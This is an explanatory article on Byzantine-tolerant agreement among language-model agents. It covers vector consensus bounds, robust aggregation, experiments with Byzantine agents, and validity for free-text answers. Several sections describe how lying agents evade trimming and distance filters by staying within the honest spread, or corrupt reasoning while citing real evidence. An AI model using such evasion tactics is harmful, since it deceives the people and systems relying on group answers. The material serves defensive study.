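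Zhang and colleagues prove that testing for r-robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large networks. They also show that bad networks are unusual among random ones, which become r-robust at about the same density of links at which they become r-connected. A network is r-connected if removing fewer than r participants cannot split it. A designer can avoid the test by building a network of known robustness. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives constructions that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links. Fewer links also suit language-model agents, which have to read every message they receive. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses such networks for agents that score one another's answers.

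### From numbers to vectors

An embedding consists of hundreds of numbers, and running approximate agreement separately on each one can produce an invalid result, as Vaidya and Garg show with lists of probabilities. Three honest participants hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a Byzantine participant sends (0, 0, 0). In each position, trimming removes the 0 and the 2/3 and leaves 1/6. The result, (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), is within the honest range in every position, but its entries add up to 1/2 instead of 1, so it is not a valid list of probabilities.

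In 2013, Mendes and Herlihy and, independently, Vaidya and Garg defined an output vector as valid if it lies in the convex hull of the vectors that honest participants propose. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. If all honest participants propose lists of probabilities, every point in the hull is also a list of probabilities.

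This form of validity requires more participants as the number of dimensions, d, grows. For example, three participants, A, B and C, might hold vectors that form the corners of a triangle in the plane, and one of the three may be Byzantine. Nobody knows which one, so the decision must be valid whichever it is. If A is Byzantine, the decision must be on the side between B and C, and likewise for the other two. No point is on all three sides, so three participants are too few.

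Four participants are enough in the plane. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is a valid decision no matter which participant lies. Otherwise the points form a quadrilateral, and the point where its diagonals cross is a valid decision because it lies in every triangle formed by three of the corners. In three dimensions, four participants are again too few, because the four faces of a triangular pyramid have no point in common.

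In d dimensions, Vaidya and Garg use the origin and the d vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere as the participants' inputs. Leaving out the vector with a 1 in position i forces the decision to have a 0 in that position. Together, these conditions allow only the origin, but leaving out the origin rules it out as well. So d + 1 participants cannot tolerate one liar. For f liars, exact agreement on a synchronous network requires at least (d + 1)f + 1 participants, and also at least 3f + 1, as for single numbers.

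They prove that this many participants are enough. Everyone distributes its vector with a Byzantine broadcast protocol, so all honest participants hold the same list. Each honest participant then forms the hull of every set left by removing f vectors from the list, and uses the same fixed rule to choose a point that lies in all the hulls. A theorem by Helge Tverberg guarantees that such a point exists. The point is valid because one of the sets contains only honest vectors.

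For embeddings with 768 dimensions, a common size, tolerating one Byzantine agent requires a group of (768 + 1) × 1 + 1 = 770, and tolerating two requires 1,539. Approximate agreement on an asynchronous network requires (d + 2)f + 1 agents, or 771 for one Byzantine agent. A group of ten agents would almost never have a decision that is valid regardless of which agent lies, because almost any ten vectors in 768 dimensions form a shape like the triangle or the pyramid. Every vector is a corner, and no point belongs to all the smaller shapes left by removing one corner at a time.

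### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, tried several weaker forms of validity and call some of their results "somewhat disappointing". One form requires only that any k coordinates of the decision lie in the hull of the same k coordinates of the honest vectors. For k = 1, the decision must lie in the smallest box around the honest vectors with sides parallel to the axes, and 3f + 1 participants are enough. For k = 2 or more, the weaker condition does not reduce the number of participants needed.

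Allowing decisions within a fixed distance of the hull does not reduce the number of participants needed either. A triangle with sides of a kilometre has no point within a metre of all three sides. Embeddings usually have length 1, so they can't be spread arbitrarily far apart, but an allowance for them still makes sense only relative to the distances between them. When Xiang and Vaidya let the allowance grow with the distances between honest vectors, they needed one fewer participant for f = 1. In 768 dimensions, 769 participants can then decide on a point whose distance from the hull is at most 1/767 of the largest distance between honest vectors.

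More recent work replaces the hull with the smallest ball that contains all honest vectors. If the decision must lie inside this ball, the number of participants needed still depends on the dimension d. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) proves that more than (d + 1)f participants are enough, the same number as for the hull. Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, allow results up to √6 (about 2.45) times the ball's radius from its centre. Their synchronous protocol then needs only n > 3f in any number of dimensions.

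The protocol draws the smallest enclosing ball around every set of at least n − f received vectors and looks for a region that lies in all these balls. Any three of the sets leave out at most 3f participants, so if n is greater than 3f, they share a member whose vector lies in all three balls. All the balls may still have no common point, but Milentijević and Schmid prove that increasing every radius by a factor of √(3/2), or about 22 per cent, always creates one. Each participant then moves to the centre of the smallest ball around the common region. Each round therefore shrinks the radius of the ball around the honest values to at most 87 per cent of its previous length.

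The table compares these conditions for one Byzantine participant on a synchronous network with 768-dimensional vectors.

| Where the decision must lie | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| In the convex hull of the honest vectors | 770 |
| In the hull for every pair of coordinates | 770 |
| Within a fixed distance of the hull | 770 |
| Within 1/767 of the largest honest distance from the hull | 769 are enough |
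| In the box around the honest vectors | 4 |
| Within 2.45 radii of the centre of the honest ball | 4 |

The last two conditions are practical but weak. Melnyk (2026), in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, points out that the box depends on the choice of axes, and the axes of an embedding have no special meaning. The ball does not depend on the axes, but the factor of 2.45 makes its condition loose. If two honest embeddings of length 1 are 60 degrees apart and the others lie between them, the condition allows an embedding up to 82 degrees from the midway direction. On an asynchronous network, the protocol needs more than 4f participants and the factor rises to 6.32.

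Melnyk keeps the hull condition, which still requires 770 participants, but improves the speed. Each round of her protocol shrinks the radius of the honest ball to at most 71 per cent of its previous value. Reducing the radius a hundredfold takes at most 14 rounds, compared with 33 for Milentijević and Schmid's synchronous protocol. The best earlier protocol guaranteed only that the largest distance between honest vectors would shrink to 94 per cent of its previous value each round, and it needed up to 69 rounds to reduce that distance a hundredfold.

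### Robust averages

A decision can lie in the hull and still be far from the average of the honest vectors, which is usually what matters in machine learning. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) reports that existing rules for choosing a point common to all the hulls can be arbitrarily worse at approximating this average than the best possible rule.

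In distributed machine learning, many computers, called workers, train one model together. Each uses its own data to calculate a gradient, a vector that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. A server averages the gradients and updates the model. If the server is trusted, equivocation is no longer a concern. But a single Byzantine worker that knows the other gradients can set the mean to any value, so researchers have developed aggregation rules that limit such workers' influence.

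The next table applies the best-known rules to five vectors, x₁ to x₅. Four honest participants send (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), which have a mean of (1.25, 1.25). The liar sends (20, 20).

| Rule | Formula for the result y | Vectors needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | y = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n | all honest | (5, 5) |
| Coordinate-wise median | in each coordinate, the median of the n values | 2f + 1 | (1, 1) |
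| Trimmed mean | in each coordinate, the mean without the f lowest and f highest values | 2f + 1 | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Geometric median | the y that minimises \|x₁ − y\| + … + \|xₙ − y\| | 2f + 1 | (1, 1) |
| Krum | the xᵢ with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | 2f + 3 | (1, 1) |

The first coordinates are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 20. Their median is 1, and the trimmed mean is the average of 0, 1 and 4. The second coordinates give the same results. The plain mean tolerates no Byzantine participants. The other four rules tolerate just under half, although Krum needs two more vectors than the other three.

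The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, here 34.6. Each vector pulls on it with the same strength at any distance, so the liar gains nothing by moving from (20, 20) to (2,000, 2,000). If all honest vectors lie within a distance r of some point c, the geometric median lies within 2r(n − f)/(n − 2f) of c, in any number of dimensions. This bound is 2.67r for one liar among five, and it grows quickly as the liars approach half of the group.

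Krum gives each vector a score and picks the vector with the lowest. With n = 5 and f = 1, the score is the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest neighbours. The vector (1, 1) scores 2 + 10 = 12, (0, 0) scores 18, the other two honest vectors score 26 each, and the liar's vector scores 1,312. There are always n − f − 1 other honest vectors to compare an honest vector with, so liars cannot raise its score by submitting distant vectors. Krum returns one of the submitted vectors, so with embeddings the result corresponds to an answer that some agent wrote, whereas an average may not match any text.

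Rules that treat each coordinate separately can also give a result outside the hull. For the three lists of probabilities above, the coordinate-wise median is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) even when no participant lies. Their geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is inside the hull.

### Lies within the honest spread

The liar at (20, 20) was easy to handle because it was far from everyone else. Two well-known attacks on distributed learning, "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires", instead use values that look ordinary. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) discusses both as precedents for attacks on groups of language-model agents.

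In "A Little Is Enough", the liars estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate, then all send the same vector, a small number of standard deviations from the mean. Some honest values are further out on the same side, so a rule that removes extremes removes those first. The liars' vectors also support one another because they are identical.

In "Fall of Empires", the liars send the mean of the honest gradients multiplied by a small negative number. They want the aggregated vector to have a negative inner product with the true gradient, so that the update makes the model worse. The vector they send is short, so it does not stand out if honest gradients vary a lot.

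A one-coordinate example shows both attacks. Seven honest workers send −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Four dishonest workers join them, the most that Krum tolerates in a group of eleven. In the first attack, they each send −1, which is one standard deviation below the honest mean. In the second, they each send −0.5, which is the honest mean multiplied by −0.5.

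| Rule | "A Little Is Enough" | "Fall of Empires" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Median (here also the geometric median) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Krum | −1 | −0.5 |

Every robust rule returns a number with the wrong sign, while the plain mean gets the sign right. The robust rules discard or discount the high honest values that would have offset the liars' values. The theorems still hold, because all the results lie between −2 and 4, the range of the honest values, but that range is too wide for the guarantee to be useful. If the honest values all lay between 0.9 and 1.1, four liars could not push the median below 0.9.

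Liars are harder to spot in higher dimensions. Suppose honest vectors vary independently in 768 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest vector is about √768, or 27.7, from the mean. If liars submit the mean shifted by half a standard deviation in every coordinate, their vectors are only 13.9 away, so a distance filter strict enough to reject these would also reject most honest vectors. Liars can also push in the same direction at every training step, while honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

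Xu and colleagues conclude that a geometric filter can separate liars from honest participants only if lying moves a vector further than honest participants' vectors already differ from each other. They find that embeddings of honest agents' written reasoning often don't meet this condition. Honest agents may also differ for good reason, as when each sees a different part of the evidence, a case Brito and Baquero (2026) study in *When Latent Agents Lie*. An agent can then be an outlier because it alone has seen a decisive fact, and a rule that discards outliers would discard that fact.

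## Can language-model agents agree on a single number?

Two preprints from 2026 report tests of language-model agents on a very simple version of the problem, in which every answer is a whole number between 0 and 50. A program can check whether two numbers are equal, so the vagueness of language cannot explain a failure to agree.

### Agreement among cooperative agents

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) designed a game for groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round it sends everyone a proposal and a few sentences of reasoning, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent benefits from the group choosing one number over another. A run counts as valid consensus only if all honest agents end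 up with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

If all agents are honest, a short program can win this game in two rounds. In the first round, each agent proposes its starting number. In the second, each proposes the lowest number it has seen, and then everyone votes to stop. The language models did much worse, even with no Byzantine agents.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
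|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned of possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most failed runs ran out of time. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning possible traitors makes agreement harder, and the groups that got no warning also finished in about half the time. But according to the paper's appendix, those groups were told that everyone was honest and that they should trust each other. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and agents given neither might do as well as either group or fall somewhere in between.

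The size of the effect is also uncertain. Berdoz and colleagues report 600 runs, but the design they describe, with 25 runs for each combination of two models, three group sizes and two prompts, gives only 300. If the percentage for each prompt comes from 75 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 31 percentage points.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) found a similar effect in a different game in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*. Four agents each broadcast one word and then choose whether to cooperate. They do best if all four cooperate, but an agent that cooperates gets nothing if anyone else refuses. When the prompt told agents that they could see only some of the others' words, all four cooperated in at most 5 per cent of rounds. When the same restrictions applied but the prompt didn't mention them, all four cooperated in 80 to 100 per cent of rounds. That prompt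 also left out the number of players, so agents may not have realised that any words were missing.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, so they could not equivocate. Even so, a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most runs again timed out, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number.

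The Byzantine agents' prompt told them to prevent agreement, and they won if time ran out. They weren't trying to steer the group towards a number of their choice, so the result doesn't show that this would be hard. Stopping the game early took a vote of two thirds of all agents, including the Byzantine ones. With three or four Byzantine agents voting to continue, the game could end early only if all eight honest agents voted to stop in the same round.

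### Trimming what the agents see

Anand and Pappas used a game without a stop vote, so its failures cannot come from a stopping rule. The game runs for a fixed number of rounds and succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number at the end, whether or not anyone started with it. The 15 honest agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and saw only the proposals from the previous round. The Byzantine agents tried to split the group, some by proposing very high numbers and others very low ones.

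With 15 honest agents, the classical bound of n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven Byzantine agents. Agents that relied on the prompt alone often failed with far fewer. In a second version of the game, a program removed the f lowest and f highest proposals before each honest agent saw the rest and freely chose its next number. In the main experiment, with 30 runs per setting, this filter raised the success rate to about 100 per cent.

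Further tests varied the temperature, the number of rounds and the filter's setting, with only ten runs per combination. The next table gives the results by temperature.

| Temperature | Byzantine agents | Prompt only | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

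Extra rounds did not help the agents that lacked the filter. With six Byzantine agents, every run failed, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With nine, one run in thirty succeeded.

The individual percentages for the unfiltered agents are unreliable because each comes from only ten runs. With two Byzantine agents and a temperature of 0.5, the success rate was 10 per cent in the temperature test, 40, 70 and 20 per cent with 10, 20 and 30 rounds in the rounds test, and 30 per cent in the test of the filter's setting. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 40 per cent, and seven in ten with a true rate of about 40 to 89 per cent, so these runs are too few to tell whether the number of rounds matters. The filter's effect is much larger than this noise. Over all the combinations in the table, 59 of 60 runs succeeded with the filter and 17 of 60 without it.

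In practice, nobody knows the exact number of Byzantine agents. Anand and Pappas therefore tested groups with zero, two or four Byzantine agents while keeping the filter set to remove six numbers from each end. All 30 of these runs succeeded, compared with 11 of 30 without the filter.

The filter raised the success rate from 60 to 100 per cent even in runs without Byzantine agents, where it had no lies to remove. Removing twelve numbers from a group of fifteen leaves each agent only two or three from the middle, which are probably close together. Much of the filter's benefit may therefore come from making the choice easier.

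The filter also faced a weak attack. The Byzantine agents proposed extreme numbers, which trimming is designed to remove, and nobody told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a Byzantine agent could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers. The weak attack also explains why the filter kept working with more than seven Byzantine agents. Beyond the classical bound, every protocol is vulnerable to some attack, but these agents did not use one that defeats the filter.

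In a separate test, not every pair of agents had a direct link. The network met the exact condition for trimming with up to four Byzantine agents. Within that limit, the agents already agreed in most runs without the filter, so adding it made little difference.

### Protocols in prompts and protocols in code

Neither study contradicts the classical theorems, because these agents had no protocol to follow. Berdoz and colleagues told each agent to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree. Anand and Pappas told agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. Both instructions are advice about a goal, and they can fail even when every agent follows them. For instance, if two agents hold 10 and 40 and each adopts the other's number, they will swap numbers in every round.

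Neither study tested an exact rule in the prompt, such as "propose the lowest number you have received", so the results do not show how reliably small models would follow one. An agent that misapplied such a rule would count as faulty under the theory, even if it was trying to cooperate. A group of sixteen can tolerate five faulty participants, but more than five could make a mistake, especially if they share a model and a prompt.

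A rule written in code does not have this problem. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of a loop, which the programming language guarantees will run the specified number of times. A model told to repeat a step will probably do so, but it might not. The paper recommends that ordinary code control the workflow and call the model only for tasks that need judgement, such as writing a summary.

Software of this kind already exists. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that stores a protocol as a set of states and permitted actions. At each step, the library offers the model only the actions allowed in the current state and rejects any other action before it takes effect. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes Aegean, a system in which a central coordinator manages the rounds of discussion and checks for a quorum while the agents' answers are still arriving.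 The agents supply only the answers, and the coordinator, which is a trusted aggregator, runs the protocol.

The filter that Anand and Pappas tested puts only half of the classical algorithm into code. The success rate was high, but there was no guarantee because the model still chose the next number, which the algorithm calculates by a fixed rule. To restore the guarantee, the code would have to calculate that number too, and the model would choose only the starting number.

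In the game by Berdoz and colleagues, agents running ordinary code could agree quickly even if four of the twelve were Byzantine. Byzantine agents cannot send different numbers to different recipients, so everyone receives the same list in the first round. If every honest agent's program then proposes the sixth-lowest number on the list, all eight honest agents hold the same number in the second round, and their eight votes are enough to end the game. That number lies between the lowest and highest honest proposals, because at most four numbers on the list are false. It might still be a number that only a Byzantine agent proposed, which the game would count as invalid. No protocol can rule this out, since all twelve agents may propose different numbers and the honest agents cannot tell from the list which ones are false.

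### Would stronger models succeed?

The models tested have 3 to 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated either game with a frontier model, so the percentages describe only small models. Results from related games suggest that stronger models agree much more often when no agent lies.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of 4 to 16 agents could agree on 0 or 1 while exchanging messages only with their neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout in 67 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 85 per cent of cases in these small networks, but its success rate fell to almost zero with 100 agents.

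*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) offers an explanation of why size matters. In its simulations, agents choose between two equally good options. One agent at a time sees what all the others currently favour and chooses again. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

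For most models, a simple formula describes these choices. Let m be the lead of the first option, which is the number of agents in favour of it minus the number against, divided by the group size N. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then approximately

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random.

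When almost everyone favours the first option, m is close to 1, and each agent still chooses the other option with probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one only if β is greater than (ln N)/2, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Larger groups need a stronger tendency to follow the majority, but in most models it weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

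The closest test of a 2026 frontier model is *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), in which 36 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half the agents earned more if the group chose red and the other half if it chose blue, but no agent earned anything unless all of them agreed. Across six versions of the game, ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 runs, while six older open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 runs.

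The way agents were connected could still prevent agreement, even with the stronger model. In a network of nine tightly linked groups of four, ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents agreed in 18 of 30 runs when neighbours could exchange messages and in none of 30 when they could only see each other's colours. Agents that follow the majority of their neighbours can get stuck when different parts of the network settle on different colours.

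A larger model did not always do better, either. When every message reached the whole group, agents using the open model Qwen 2.5 3B agreed in all 30 runs, while those using the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B agreed in none. Jones and colleagues found that the larger model rarely switched from its preferred colour.

None of these three studies included Byzantine agents. El Mir and colleagues did, and some of their groups contained Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a single agent that refuses to cooperate makes success impossible in their game, so it cannot show whether strong models would withstand a liar. Strong models might even be easier to manipulate in one respect. If honest agents are evenly split and tend to follow the majority, a few coordinated liars could decide which side wins.

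Strong models can also write the protocol. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), coding agents that use GPT-6.1 Sol write consensus protocols as programs and revise them over repeated rounds of testing. The model is not used when the protocol runs, and the participants execute ordinary code that engineers can inspect and test.

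## Why do the classical guarantees fail for free-text answers?

Suppose an online shop's checkout service stops working, and the shop asks seven language-model agents to explain the failure in one sentence each. The cause is a bug in a new software release, which kept opening database connections without closing them until none were available. Up to two agents may be Byzantine, so n = 7 and f = 2, and a quorum has five members.

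| Agent | Answer |
|---|---|
| A | The database ran out of connections. |
| B | No database connections were left. |
| C | The new release leaked database connections until none were left. |
| D | A bug in the new release brought the service down. |
| E | The new release had a bug that took the service offline. |
| X, Y | An expired certificate blocked all payments. |

Agents A to E are honest and give true answers, though most of the answers are incomplete. Agents X and Y are Byzantine and send the same false sentence.

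### No sentence gets five signatures

A certificate needs a quorum of signatures on one exact string, but no two honest agents wrote the same string. Xu and Ounis say this is why classical agreement does not fit agents that write text. If each of the seven agents signs its own sentence, the two liars' identical false sentence gets two signatures, while each of the five honest agents' true sentences gets only one. A trusted aggregator that picks the most frequent string would therefore choose the false answer.

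The agents can still agree on a string if one of them proposes a sentence and the others sign it. In PBFT, the primary would propose its answer and the backups would vote for it, whether or not they would have written it themselves. Agreement therefore holds whether the group settles on the shortage of connections because A is the primary or on the expired certificate because X is. To keep X's sentence out, the honest agents need a rule for rejecting proposals, and an obvious one is to reject any sentence that does not mean the same as their own.

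### Which answers mean the same?

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two answers as the same if a small language model judges that each follows from the other, given the question. By this test, A matches B and D matches E. C matches none of the others, because the other honest answers follow from C's, but C's does not follow from any of them.

The test is strict. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two correct descriptions of mammals fail it because one adds "like humans and dogs". *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) therefore requires entailment in only one direction.

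This looser test is not transitive. A matches C, and C matches D, but A does not match D, because A omits the release and D omits the database. Grouping answers by meaning works cleanly only if sameness is transitive, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as part of the strongest assumption that any such measure makes. Without transitivity, the groups depend on the method. The program by Kuhn and colleagues compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) instead puts two answers in the same group if a chain of matches connects them.

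| Test for a match | How groups form | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same characters | any method | A / B / C / D / E / XY |
| Entailment both ways | any method | AB / C / DE / XY |
| Entailment one way | first member, starting from A | ABC / DE / XY |
| Entailment one way | first member, starting from E | CDE / AB / XY |
| Entailment one way | chains of matches | ABCDE / XY |

The same seven answers can produce a win for the shortage of connections, a win for the faulty release, or a three-way tie, depending on how they are grouped. If each agent groups the answers in the order it receives them, two honest agents can pick different winners. The agents can prevent this by first agreeing on an order, but then whoever sets the order, which in PBFT is the primary, can choose the winner.

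The strict test can also fail to be transitive in practice, because the model that judges entailment makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may depend on the order in which answers are compared, though they saw no noticeable problem in their data, mostly short factual answers. They checked 300 judgements by hand for each of two sets of questions and found about 93 and 95 per cent correct. Accuracy fell to 61 per cent for answers generated at a high temperature, which were often nonsensical. Seven answers form 21 pairs, and if each judgement were right 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 21 would be right only about one time in five. A single mistake can change the groups, though not every mistake does.

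Other methods have similar trouble. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with human ones. Methods based on a large language model, a smaller entailment model or embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose, then, that honest agents use entailment to decide whether to sign a proposal, and that X and Y refuse to sign anything true.

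- If they require entailment both ways, no true sentence from the table gets more than two signatures, and the group never decides.
- If they require only that the proposal entail their own answer, C's sentence gets all five honest signatures. But so does "The new release leaked database connections until none were left, and an expired certificate blocked all payments." X can attach any falsehood to a true sentence.
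- If they require only that their own answer entail the proposal, X can add nothing false. But a sentence that follows from all five honest answers has to be vague, such as "A technical problem stopped the service."

### Whose answer may the group choose?

The ordinary validity condition applies only if all honest participants propose the same value. If even one of them proposes something else, the condition allows any decision, as Cachin, Mićić and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quick Order Fairness*. A to E propose five different strings, so ordinary validity would allow the group to choose the liars' sentence, one that nobody wrote, or even a preset answer such as "Cause unknown".

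The natural remedy is strong validity, which requires the decision to be a value that some honest participant proposed. (*On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) calls this Correct-Proposal Validity and uses the name Strong Validity for the ordinary condition.) If only two values are possible, strong and ordinary validity are equivalent, as York University's *Exercise #6* (2008) notes. When honest participants disagree, at least one of them has proposed each value, so either decision satisfies strong validity.

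Neiger showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (1993) that strong validity requires more honest participants when more values are possible. Fitzi and Garay studied the same problem in *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003), and Cachin and colleagues restate Fitzi and Garay's bound as n > f × |V|, where |V| is the number of possible values.

A group of ten agents, up to two of whom may be Byzantine, with five possible answers shows why. Here n equals f × |V|, so the group is one agent too small. Suppose all ten agents are honest and each answer has two supporters. The protocol must decide on one answer, say the third. Now suppose the third answer's two supporters are Byzantine but send the same messages they would send if they were honest. The other eight agents can't tell the difference, so they decide on the third answer again, although no honest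 agent proposed it. The same argument works for whichever answer the protocol picks.

Signatures, extra rounds and a trusted aggregator do not help, because these liars behave just like honest agents with a different opinion. Adding an eleventh agent does help if there is a trusted aggregator. When eleven agents choose among five answers, some answer has at least three supporters. At least one of those supporters is honest, so the aggregator can safely return that answer.

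Without an aggregator, an uncertain network raises the requirement further. Participants can wait for only n − f proposals, and some value must have f + 1 supporters among those, so n − f must be greater than f × |V|. With five possible answers (|V| = 5) and two Byzantine agents (f = 2), at least thirteen participants are needed.

Free text allows far too many possible answers to meet the bound in practice. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. Most are nonsense, but even if only a million were sensible answers, tolerating one Byzantine agent would take more than a million agents. To meet the bound, the seven agents in the example could have at most three possible answers to choose from, even with a trusted aggregator.

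The bound describes the worst case, in which support is divided among many answers. If three of the seven agents give the same answer, at least one of them is honest. An aggregator can therefore return any answer with three supporters and report "no result" if no answer has that many. The group is then no longer guaranteed to reach an answer, and it still needs a reliable way to tell when three answers are the same.

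Fitzi and Garay also defined δ-differential validity, which does not depend on the number of possible values. It requires that no other value have over δ more honest supporters than the decision. Cachin and colleagues report that δ must be at least 2f on an asynchronous network. For the seven agents, the smallest allowed δ is 4, so the condition rules out a decision only if all five honest agents propose the same answer and the decision differs from it. Ordinary validity already covers that case. The condition is more useful in a large group. With 50 agents, two of them Byzantine, an answer that 30 honest agents support cannot lose to one that 18 support. But if every honest agent words its answer differently, each string has one honest supporter, and the condition again allows any decision.

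A weaker form of validity does not allow smaller groups either. Civit and colleagues prove that with 3f or fewer participants on a partially synchronous network, a validity condition is achievable only if some fixed decision satisfies it whatever the participants propose.

### Replacing the count with a test

Some systems can check an answer directly, so it does not matter who proposed it. External validity requires the decision v to satisfy P(v) = true, where P is a test that all participants share and can compute efficiently. Blockchains use such tests to reject a block of transactions that spends the same money twice. Cachin and colleagues note that PBFT and HotStuff can easily provide external validity if each participant applies the test to every proposed value.

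The number of possible answers no longer matters, because nobody has to count supporters. A Byzantine agent may even propose the winning answer, provided that the answer passes the test. But all honest participants must get the same result from the test. If some accept a proposal and others reject it, the proposal may never gather a quorum. A test that uses a language model to judge proposals can fail in this way, since two participants may get different results for the same text.

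Good tests exist for some kinds of text.

| Text | Possible test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | run it on a fixed set of inputs | its behaviour on other inputs |
| Proof in a formal language | run a proof checker | the theorem may not be the one the user wanted |
| Quotation | search for it in the source | it may mislead out of context |
| Explanation of a failure | remove the suspected cause and replay the traffic | another change may also have stopped the failure |

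For the checkout service, engineers could replay the afternoon's traffic on a test system, first with the new release and then with the old one. If only the new release fails, D and E's explanation passes the check. X and Y's explanation doesn't pass if renewing the certificate makes no difference. Running these checks takes much more work than comparing sentences, and the agents must agree in advance on the recorded traffic and on what counts as a failure.

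A test that takes less work would accept any explanation that cites a real line from the service's log. It would catch invented evidence, but X could cite a real warning about the certificate and draw a false conclusion from it. Xu and Ounis built attacks of this kind, which cite only real evidence but corrupt the reasoning from it to the conclusion.

A program can usually check only the form of an essay, a piece of advice or a forecast. External validity then guarantees only that the answer has the right form, so a Byzantine primary can choose any well-formed answer.

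### Honest replicas can write different text

The state machine approach requires deterministic replicas, and a language model that samples its words is not deterministic. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but the model's output often still varies.

One reason is that computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two possible next words have almost the same probability, this tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different text, and the two replies may end up very different.

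The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. Berkowitz, in *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference*, explains that batch size affects the arithmetic, so identical prompts can produce different text. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which names this dependence on server load as the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying replies. The effect is not limited to graphics processors.

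*The Unseen Variable* describes how the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and received 80 different completions. When the lab replaced the numerical routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

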